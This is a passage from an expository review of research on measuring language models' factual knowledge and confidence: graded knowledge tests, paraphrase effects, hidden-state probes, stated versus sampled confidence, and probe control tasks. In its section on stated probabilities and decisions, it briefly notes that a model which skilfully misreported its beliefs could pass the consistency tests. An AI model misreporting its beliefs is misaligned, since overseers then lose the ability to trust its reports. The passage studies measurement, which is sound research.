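Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a graded version of this test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out whether teaching a model new facts makes it hallucinate, they first had to establish which facts it already knew. They kept the question fixed and varied the examples before it. For example, a question about one person's occupation followed four solved questions about other people's occupations. They drew ten such sets of examples at random for each kind of question. With each set, Google's PaLM 2-S model answered the question once at temperature 0 and 16 times at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

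| Category | Ten answers at temperature 0 | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of 81,700 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
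| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

The categories predicted how well the model answered test questions after short fine-tuning on other questions. It correctly answered 95 to 99% of the highly known questions, 53 to 70% of the maybe known, 7 to 14% of the weakly known and at most 2% of the unknown. Using fewer than ten sets of examples made the labels less accurate, as shown by the fine-tuned model answering more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly. Grading by exact match was fairly reliable, since 90 of 100 answers that did not match the reference exactly were wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases or gave a different level of detail.

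The weakly known category is the most doubtful, since one right answer in 160 is enough to qualify. The model's answers for Scott McGrew's occupation included film director, actor, musician and journalist, which looks much like guessing common ones. If a guess has a 1% chance of being right, at least one of 160 independent guesses will be right about 80% of the time.

Later researchers have simplified the scheme. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses three categories, depending on whether the model answers correctly with all, some or none of the sets of examples. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) applied the original categories to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and kept only the highly known and unknown facts. As a Qwen model learned unknown facts, its accuracy on highly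 known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 percentage points, but accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts. So a model can answer a question correctly with every set of examples and still get it wrong after modest further training.

### Changing the wording

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the question itself, using GPT-4.1 mini to paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical datasets. They discarded paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. People who examined about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Thirteen models then answered every version with random sampling switched off, so that any differences between a model's answers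 came from the wording.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B answered 16.9% of questions correctly both in their original wording and by majority vote over all versions. But the majority grade (right, wrong or not attempted) differed from the original grade on 23% of questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1.

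Some of this instability is in whether the model answers at all. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B got conflicting grades on 47% of questions. Only about 1% of its answers were right, so most of those conflicts were probably between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to at least one version of a question as a sign of latent knowledge. By that standard, some models could answer an additional 30% of questions. But more versions also give a model more chances to guess, and an experiment in the same paper suggests that guessing contributes to the gain. When seven models wrote their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, six gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the share of its attempts that were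 right fell from 19% to 15%. Only GPT-4.1 gained right answers (39.4% to 41.8%) with almost no increase in wrong ones.

Multiple-choice answers also change with wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models chose at least two different options across paraphrases of the same question in 15 to 30% of cases. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), replacing only the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy on easy science questions by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. The paper attributes the gain to knowledge that the original wording did not bring out.

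However, a model that scored the options at random would also gain. With four options and one wording each, the right option would score highest a quarter of the time. If the right option is given the best score from three wordings while each wrong option has only one, it would score highest half the time. Rewording the wrong options in the same way would remove this advantage. Better evidence from the same paper is that some models failed multiple-choice questions they had answered correctly in open form.

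Agreement between templates can also measure a model's confidence. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used five sentence templates for each of 60 kinds of fact, three from an existing dataset and two added with ChatGPT. For each template, the model's answer was the candidate that made the sentence most probable. Suppose four templates select Afghanistan as someone's place of death, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the fifth selects Iran. The agreement score for Afghanistan is 4/5 = 0.8. A second score, average confidence, is the sum of those four probabilities divided by all five templates, which gives 0.6.

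Average confidence had the lowest calibration error of four measures in 15 of the 17 models that generate text from left to right. For Qwen3.5 4B, its error was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the probability from a single template. The comparison is not exact because Kissling and colleagues scored the answer with the lowest probability when the templates disagreed, so the two measures did not always apply to the same answer.

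### Mapping known and unknown facts

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified graded test on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, each with one question in Arabic and one in English, and tested five open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model answered each question eight times at temperature 0.7. A fact counted as known if at least six answers were right, weak if two to five were, and unknown if one or none was. The instructions were always the same and included no examples, so this method samples repeatedly, as Gekhman and colleagues did, but doesn't vary the prompt as they did.

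Between 67 and 93% of facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. When the researchers repeated the test on about 5,000 facts with Gemma 4 12B, the label stayed the same for 98.9% of unknown facts, 93.3% of known facts and 59.6% of weak facts. The low figure for weak facts may reflect the small sample of eight answers per test rather than instability in the model's state. With eight answers, a fact that a model gets right exactly a quarter of the time would be labelled "weak" in only 63% of tests.

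The paper's title refers to the overlap between models, which is the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one. For models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones. Much of this contrast comes from the large number of unknown facts. If two models each failed on a random 90% of facts, the overlap would be 0.82 for unknown facts and 0.05 for known ones. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that known facts overlap more relative to chance, at 5 to 12 times the expected level, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown facts.

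They also conclude that the unknown facts are missing from the models, not just hard to extract, partly because the models never gave a right answer in eight attempts for 91 to 98% of these facts. Eight attempts with one prompt are limited evidence for this, because extra prompts improved the labels in the 2024 study. Letting Gemma 4 12B reason before answering also raised the share of known facts in Arabic from 6.5% to 9.0%, so changing the format can elicit some of the facts labeled unknown.

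Aijaz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and it could predict much of the map before the model wrote anything. They used 5,000 questions per model, half about facts the model knew and half about facts it never answered correctly in eight attempts.

| Model | Best layer | AUROC at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.953 |
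| Gemma 4 12B | 33 of 48 | 0.923 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 of 60 | 0.890 |

Leaving out weak facts makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The length of the question and the popularity of its topic predicted little on their own, with AUROCs of at most 0.58 and 0.60. The probe did no better than chance at the input layer, but this control is uninformative because the last token of the prompt is a chat-format token that is the same for every question. None of these checks tests whether the probe is detecting the type of question, which might be easier to detect than knowledge of a particular fact.

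The AUROC was lowest for the largest model. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge may be harder to read from a single hidden state. But three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and each probe had to detect a different set of known facts.

### Stated probabilities under different scoring rules

Researchers can also test a model's stated probability by changing the prompt. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described patients to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout and asked for the probability that each patient had a condition such as heart disease. In a second version of the prompt, they added that the model's score would depend on the squared error of its stated probability, as in the Brier score.

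This scoring rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, the expected penalty for reporting p is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Reporting 1 would give 0.30. The extra sentence should therefore leave an honest report unchanged. The paper also includes a prompt that announces absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

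The table compares the plain prompt with the squared-error prompt, averaged over four medical tasks.

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated reports, plain prompt | Root-mean-square difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Even if the prompt had no effect, two independent reports with a standard deviation of 0.10 would differ by about 0.14 on the second measure, so only Llama's reports show a clear shift. On the diabetes task, they varied by 0.04 under the plain prompt but differed by 0.25 between prompts.

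Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' actions fit their stated beliefs. In a separate conversation, they asked each model for a diagnosis and allowed it to say that it could not decide. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, the decision should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients but diagnoses 20 of them as ill. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the other 80, the model used information that its stated 30% left out. Decisions should also shift towards diagnosing illness as the stated probability rises. The researchers proved that data could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities if and only if the data meet both conditions. The proof does not require knowing what the decision-maker values.

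All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test. Knowing the decision reduced the squared error in predicting illness by 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Noise could explain part of this, because the stated probability and the decision are both imperfect readings, and two such readings contain more information than one even if the belief is stable. Decisions clearly shifted in the expected direction in nine combinations, clearly went against it in one (Llama on fever), and were inconclusive in the other six. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could pass both tests, so passing them would not prove that a model holds a belief.

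### Holding a secret choice through a dialogue

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a state that the model must create during the conversation, unlike a fact, which is already in its weights when the conversation starts. They told a model to choose one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, without revealing it, and then to answer yes-or-no questions about its choice. After each answer, they copied the conversation into a side branch and asked there which item the model had chosen, so that this exchange did not appear in the main conversation.

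The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changed, divided by the number of turns. In the number game, it was 17% for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For named things, it ranged from 11% to 38%. Nearly every conversation contained at least one change, even though these models ran at temperature 0. The visible answers could still be consistent, and a language model that checked GPT-4o's conversations found no contradictions. Training Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten items close to their first measured values reduced drift in the number game from 37% to 14%, but 95% of conversations still had a change.

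Luo and colleagues call the reported choice an internal belief, but they measured it only by asking the model. The model may never have made a choice. The instruction adds no chosen item to the text, so each side question may prompt a new selection. The models did keep to a target when the conversation stated it. A probe could test for an earlier choice by trying to predict, from the hidden states after the instruction, which item the model would name several turns later. Without such evidence, we can infer little from drift in this game about how steadily models recall facts.

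### What an unstable answer shows

Sometimes a template changes what the question means. "Where is Benedict located?" has several right answers, because more than one American town has that name. If a change in meaning explains a disagreement, careful readers should also notice a difference between the versions, and unrelated models should tend to change their answers in the same way. When Faghih and colleagues had people check the paraphrases, at most about 8% looked doubtful. Grades changed on up to 23% of questions, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain the largest effects. They could explain much of GPT-4.1's instability in mathematics, where grades changed on only 3 to 5% of questions.

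Alternatively, the model may have a stable state and the format may distort its output. The distortion should then be systematic, such as a preference for option A whatever it contains, or a threshold for answering "yes" that moves with the wording (covered later). Measuring this bias on other questions and correcting for it should make the answers agree across templates. Aijaz and colleagues found a likely example in Llama 3.1 8B, which expressed uncertainty about 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic but 5.0% of those it did not know in English. This explanation would also gain support if a probe gave the same reading under both templates while the answer changed. A change in the reading would be harder to interpret, because rewording can affect the probe as well.

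If the model has no stable state, its answers should vary about as much within a template as between templates, as they do for Turkey in the invented example. Corrections learned from other questions should not help, and hidden states recorded under one template should not predict the answer under another. The answers for Australia, which are steady within each template but opposite between templates, are better explained by a format that distorts the answer or a template that changes the question. Gekhman and colleagues combined varied prompts with repeated samples but did not probe hidden states, while Aijaz and colleagues probed hidden states under a single prompt. Probing hidden states across varied prompts and repeated samples would show whether the hidden state changes along with the answer.

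## Studies that compare several measures on the same questions

Most of the experiments described so far used different models and questions, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a probe, a set of sampled answers and a stated percentage would flag the same answers as doubtful. Ghosh and colleagues applied all three to the same questions in a pre-registered audit, committing to their predictions and pass marks before running it.

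### An audit of five Qwen2.5 models

The audit covers instruction-tuned models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model. Three of its six question sets test recall. They are SimpleQA and two sets on the most and least popular subjects in PopQA, a collection of short factual questions that records how popular each subject is on Wikipedia. The other three sets test reasoning, with one drawn from GSM8K, one from the two easiest levels of MATH and one from its two hardest levels. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set has 500 questions, with 300 for training probes, 100 for calibrating the measures and 100 for testing them. People who checked 200 of the automatic grades agreed with 195. The other five were correct mathematics answers that the grader had rejected because of their formatting.

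To measure sampling agreement, Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 0.8. Their probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether those ten answers will differ, not whether they are right. A question counts as "inconsistent" if its semantic entropy is above the median for that model and question set, so the same spread of answers may count as consistent in a hard set and inconsistent in an easy one.

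### Three formats for stated confidence

The models expressed their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three formats reflect one underlying level of confidence, they should put the questions in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

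| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and decision | −0.069 |
| Label and decision | 0.247 |

The stated confidence scores hardly varied, since 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. Answering beats passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, and at 90% confidence it has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. Either the stated scores were inflated or the models applied the scoring rule badly.

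A measure that is nearly the same for every question cannot rank the questions, so it correlates weakly with any other measure. This accounts for some of the low correlations in the table. Choosing whether to risk two points is also a different task from writing down a percentage, so the formats differ in more than wording.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence measures on 11 models and found most of the measures robust to changes in the prompt. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but stated confidence can be robust in their sense and still fail the correlation test. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a measure across prompts that produced the same answer, so a model that always outputs "95%" gets a perfect score, even though its confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

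### Agreement within and between question sets

When Ghosh and colleagues pooled all the test questions, the rank correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe's score was 0.086. After they calibrated both measures separately for each model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83.

Most of that increase reflects differences in difficulty between the question sets. Calibration converts raw scores into observed success rates. If a model gets 10% of one question set right and 60% of another, both calibrated measures will tend to be near 0.1 on the first set and near 0.6 on the second. If the two sets are the same size, their scores never overlap, and the measures are unrelated within each set, the pooled rank correlation would still be 0.75. With three such sets it would be 0.89. A correlation of 0.83 could therefore occur even if the measures agree very little about which answers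 within a set are doubtful. Sampling agreement and the probe's scores were moderately correlated in most combinations, as expected, because the probe was trained to predict how much the samples would differ.

The same effect appears in a much larger group of models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks and compared a stated score from 0 to 10 with the probability of the chosen option. When they averaged each measure over all the questions in a setting (one combination of model, task and prompt), the correlation across settings was 0.483. The correlation across individual questions within a setting averaged only 0.135. Much of the 0.483 correlation came from the difference between base and instruction-tuned models, because instruction-tuned models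 scored higher on both measures. The correlation across settings was 0.26 among base models alone and about zero among instruction-tuned models.

### Dividing the Brier score

Calibration error has a similar weakness, which becomes visible when the Brier score is split into parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy proposed in 1973. Sort N forecasts into bins. For bin k, let n_k be the number of forecasts, f_k their average and o_k the share of answers that were right. If ō is the share of right answers overall, then

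Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

reliability = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)²,

resolution = (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)²,

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Reliability measures how far forecasts are from actual success rates, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when success rates differ more between bins, which means the forecasts better separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence measure can change it.

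Ghosh and colleagues had all three measures for 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 combinations. The models answered 28.15% of these questions correctly, so the uncertainty part of the Brier score is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. The table also includes a Brier score calculated from its three parts.

| Measure | ECE (ten bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Rebuilt Brier score | Reported Brier score |
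|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1724 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1529 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1466 | 0.1465 |

For stated confidence, the calculation is 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.1724. The rebuilt scores are too high by up to 0.0011 because the formula treats every forecast in a bin as equal to the bin's average.

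A forecaster who said "28.15%" about every answer, matching the base rate, would have a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. Reliability and resolution would both be 0, leaving a Brier score of 0.2023, and the forecasts would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

In the audit, stated confidence was closer to this forecaster than the other measures were. After calibration, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations. Its resolution was 16% of the uncertainty, compared with 25% for the probe and 31% for sampling agreement. Sampling agreement had the best Brier score despite having about twice the calibration error of the others, but it took roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. The table pools the ten combinations, so some of the resolution in all three rows may come from differences in difficulty between them.

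AUROC can be misleading too, because a measure can score well just by detecting question difficulty. Xia and colleagues simulated a forecaster that used the exact difficulty of each question but ignored the answer, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

### How early the probes work

Ghosh and colleagues also predicted that probes would start to work at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning. They counted a probe as working once its AUROC reached 0.65. The pre-registered test used only five depths, spaced a quarter of the network apart. Recall probes started to work earlier by 13.6% of the network's depth, which was enough to pass the test, but a stricter permutation test gave a borderline p-value of 0.052.

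They then repeated the analysis at 21 depths and counted a probe as working once its AUROC stayed at 0.65 or above for two depths in a row. This follow-up covered the 24 combinations whose probes passed basic checks. On average, the probes started to work 7% of the way through the network for recall and 28% for reasoning (p = 0.004). The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the researchers designed the follow-up after seeing the first results.

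| Question set | Depth at which each probe started to work (% of network) |
|---|---|
| Recall (all three sets) | 5 in nine combinations, 15 in two |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 |
| MATH, easier levels | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 |
| MATH, harder levels | 5, 5, 5, 15 |

The average gap depends heavily on GSM8K. Without it, the gap falls from 21 to 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 26). Results on the hardest mathematics problems were similar to those for recall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning takes more layers.

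The early signal for recall may also reflect little more than a question's topic or wording (control experiments, covered later, examine this possibility). Ghosh and colleagues trained a text-only baseline on word frequencies in the question, with more weight on rarer words. In nine of the 11 recall combinations, the probe did no better than this baseline at the layer where it started to work. The probes' best layers beat the baseline in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13, although taking the best of 21 depths favours the probe. On GSM8K, the probe already beat the baseline at the layer where it started to work in all four combinations.

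Most of the audit's predictions failed.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The three formats for stated confidence rank questions similarly | Falsified |
| Sampling agreement has the best calibration, then the probe, then stated confidence | Falsified |
| Features of a question explain disagreements between measures, in every question set | Not supported |
| Agreement between measures differs between the base and instruction-tuned models | Could not be tested |
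| Probes work earlier for recall than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported (the effect of size was not) |

The second prediction failed because the calibration errors, computed over all available test questions, were too close to rank (0.036 to 0.043). For the third, Ghosh and colleagues initially counted 90 cases of low stated confidence with high sampling agreement and nine of the reverse. This imbalance was largely an artefact, because calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded their cut-off of 0.5. All 90 cases also came from two combinations. They could not test the fourth because the base model used almost no labels except "certain" and "no idea".

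### Trained probes against untrained measures

Sampling agreement had the best Brier score in the audit, but in an earlier comparison probes did much better than the other measures. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested eight Falcon and Mistral-family models of 7 to 47 billion parameters. They used the three measures in the audit and two others: the average log-probability of a text's tokens, and the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether a statement was true or whether it knew an answer. They compared how well the measures separated true statements from false ones, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China", and how well they predicted from a PopQA question alone whether the model would answer it correctly.

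They scored the measures by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the measure flags. Random scores give an area equal to the share of positive cases, so the chance level was 0.5 for the statements and 0.11 to 0.27 for PopQA, where the models often answered incorrectly.

On the statements, the probe scored 0.3 higher than token log-probability on average. Stated confidence came within 0.1 of the probe for only one model, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. On PopQA, the probe again scored far higher than the other measures. Those measures, including sampling agreement, were near or below chance for every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon 40B.

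Training probably explains much of the difference from the audit. Mahaut and colleagues trained their probes to predict truth or correctness directly, on about 54,000 statements or 11,000 questions. The Qwen2.5 probes learned to predict disagreement, from at most 300 questions per set. Mahaut and colleagues' other measures had no training, and on PopQA they used the log-probability of the question because there was no answer to score. Their false statements were also made by random substitution, which can make them easy to spot. When they applied the statement probes to new statements built from PopQA, the area under the curve fell by 0.15 to 0.31, to between 0.59 and 0.81.

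Rewording the inputs had little effect on the overall scores. But for some individual facts, the probe's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across paraphrases.

### Confidence stuck at the ceiling

The saturation that Ghosh and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 also occurs in other model families. In a pre-registered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly.

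| Measure on Gemma 3 4B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.701 |
| Probe, weakest of six positions | 0.619 |
| Probe, strongest of six positions | 0.837 |

The strongest probe read a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples, but this figure is not comparable to the others. Unlike ordinary sampling agreement, this measure requires the answer key because it counts how many of the ten samples were correct.

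Cacioli then tried to improve stated confidence by fine-tuning the model to report its success rate over ten samples. The pre-registered version used only questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had high success rates, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence, and its AUROC fell to 0.509. After this failure, Cacioli restored the excluded questions and reached 0.774 on new ones. Training on shuffled confidence targets gave 0.501, so learning the format alone did not produce the gain. However, the improved model almost always reported 5% or 95%, and its trivia accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. The successful version was exploratory and used one model, but it suggests that poor stated confidence is partly a matter of training.

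An earlier pre-registered study, Cacioli's *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), found the same pattern in seven models from several families. On average, 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95% or higher, and AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. The log-probability of an answer explained very little of the variation in stated confidence, partly because stated confidence hardly varied. A prompt with ten verbal categories did not help, but it was not a fair test of the categories because it also disrupted the answers. Five of the models got fewer than 5% of the questions right with that prompt.

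Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of stated scores was one of the best predictors of how strongly they correlated with output probabilities. Scores that varied more had higher correlations but were further from the probabilities in absolute terms. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the stated scores and weakened their correlation with the probabilities.

### Errors that each measure misses

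An overall ranking also doesn't show which kinds of error each measure can detect. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers into four types by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens a high probability. The name comes from the types' initials.

| | Wrong answer changes between samples | Same wrong answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: sampling agreement can detect it | Entrenched: neither measure can detect it |
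| Low token probability | Confabulation: both can detect it | Knotted: token probability can detect it |

A language model that repeatedly and confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital is making an entrenched error. Chauhan proposes that a separate judge model could catch the error if it had not learned the same mistake.

Much of this table is true by definition, because the two measures define its cells. The table is useful if recognisable kinds of question fall into the expected cells. Chauhan tested this on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For PopQA questions about obscure subjects, confabulation was the most common cell, with 38 to 50% of responses. About 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini's responses were entrenched. Chauhan suggests that a model asked for an unknown person's occupation may settle on a common answer such as "politician" and repeat it.

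The prediction for unanswerable questions was that models would invent an answer and stick to it. 62% of Llama's responses did fall into the entrenched cell. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini were about 72%, but they are not good evidence. The agreement score Chauhan selected for those two models had the same value for every question, so it could not distinguish repeated answers from changing ones.

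The evidence that the measures fail on these questions is stronger. The models fabricated an answer 88 to 93% of the time, and the best score of each type had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.59. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331, so it tended to score fabrications higher than correct responses. A probe of Llama's last layer, trained on TriviaQA, also failed (0.43), while one at layer 8 reached 0.63. Only 36 of Llama's 500 responses counted as correct, so the layer 8 result is weak evidence that the hidden states contain information the outputs do not.

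### Other families and larger models

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared confidence measures on 23 models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. They included hedges such as "probably", which they converted to numbers using native speakers' judgements of how confident each phrase sounds. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option was the best calibrated measure, followed by sampling agreement, hedges and stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five, and some were below 25%, the expected accuracy of random guessing among four options.

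The ranking did not hold for open questions. In a check on instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.54 for average token probability and 0.49 for hedges, both very poor. Output probabilities look best when the answer is a single letter, which is the format many comparisons use.

The two largest comparisons reached different conclusions about how instruction tuning affects calibration. Terranova and colleagues found that it generally improved the calibration of stated confidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a higher ECE in instruction-tuned models (0.29) than in base models (0.19). One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave the base models two worked examples of the format. Terranova and colleagues attribute the improvement they found to better instruction-following and more structured output, and worked examples would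 reduce that advantage.

There is less evidence from other settings. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little or no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities in machine translation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions and found that sampling agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence was the best of the three for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable.

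The measures agree better in larger models, though this is partly agreement between stated confidence and behaviour. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on two multiple-choice datasets. Confidence on a ten-label scale, confidence as a number and the log-probability of the chosen option all correlated to some degree. Log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labels and 0.51 to 0.68 for the numbers.

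Kumaran then showed each model its answer and let it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In seven of the eight model-dataset combinations, the labels' AUROC was more than 0.05 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness, and the median gap was 0.13. Log-probability had no consistent gap. But in the Qwen2.5 audit, stated numbers had almost no relation to the decision to answer or pass. Kumaran's models were larger and were shown their answers before deciding, and either difference might have contributed to the different result. Size alone doesn't prevent saturation, since Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time on one of the datasets.

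Stated confidence and output probability may overlap only partly because each reflects a different part of the same internal information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), hidden states predicted each measure much better than the other measure did, and adding the other measure to the hidden states did not improve the prediction much. Interventions on those states, covered later, test how a model arrives at the confidence it reports.

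## Control experiments on what probes detect

A probe that predicts right answers with an AUROC of 0.85 may be detecting a signal of truth, or it may be detecting easy questions, famous subjects or formats where guessing works. Models are more accurate in all of these cases, and their hidden states reflect them. Researchers use control experiments, such as the text-only baseline in the Qwen2.5 audit, to distinguish these explanations.

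| What the probe might detect | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Patterns the probe has memorised | Train the same probe on random labels |
| Surface features, such as topic or question format | Train a classifier that sees only the text |
| Question difficulty | Train a probe on another model's hidden states, or compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Familiarity with the subject | Use only the names and nouns in the question, or the subject's popularity |
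| Recall of something about the subject | Test the probe on errors that also draw on recall |
| The model's preference for an answer | Use pairs in which the model prefers the wrong answer |
| Truth | The probe should pass all of the tests above |

### Probes trained on random labels

A probe with enough parameters and training data can learn a task by itself, using the hidden states only to identify the words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Its control task assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control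 task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it also learned nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Which layer looks best can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

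Later researchers criticised the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe. Its method, which prompts the model for the tag, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the paper by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

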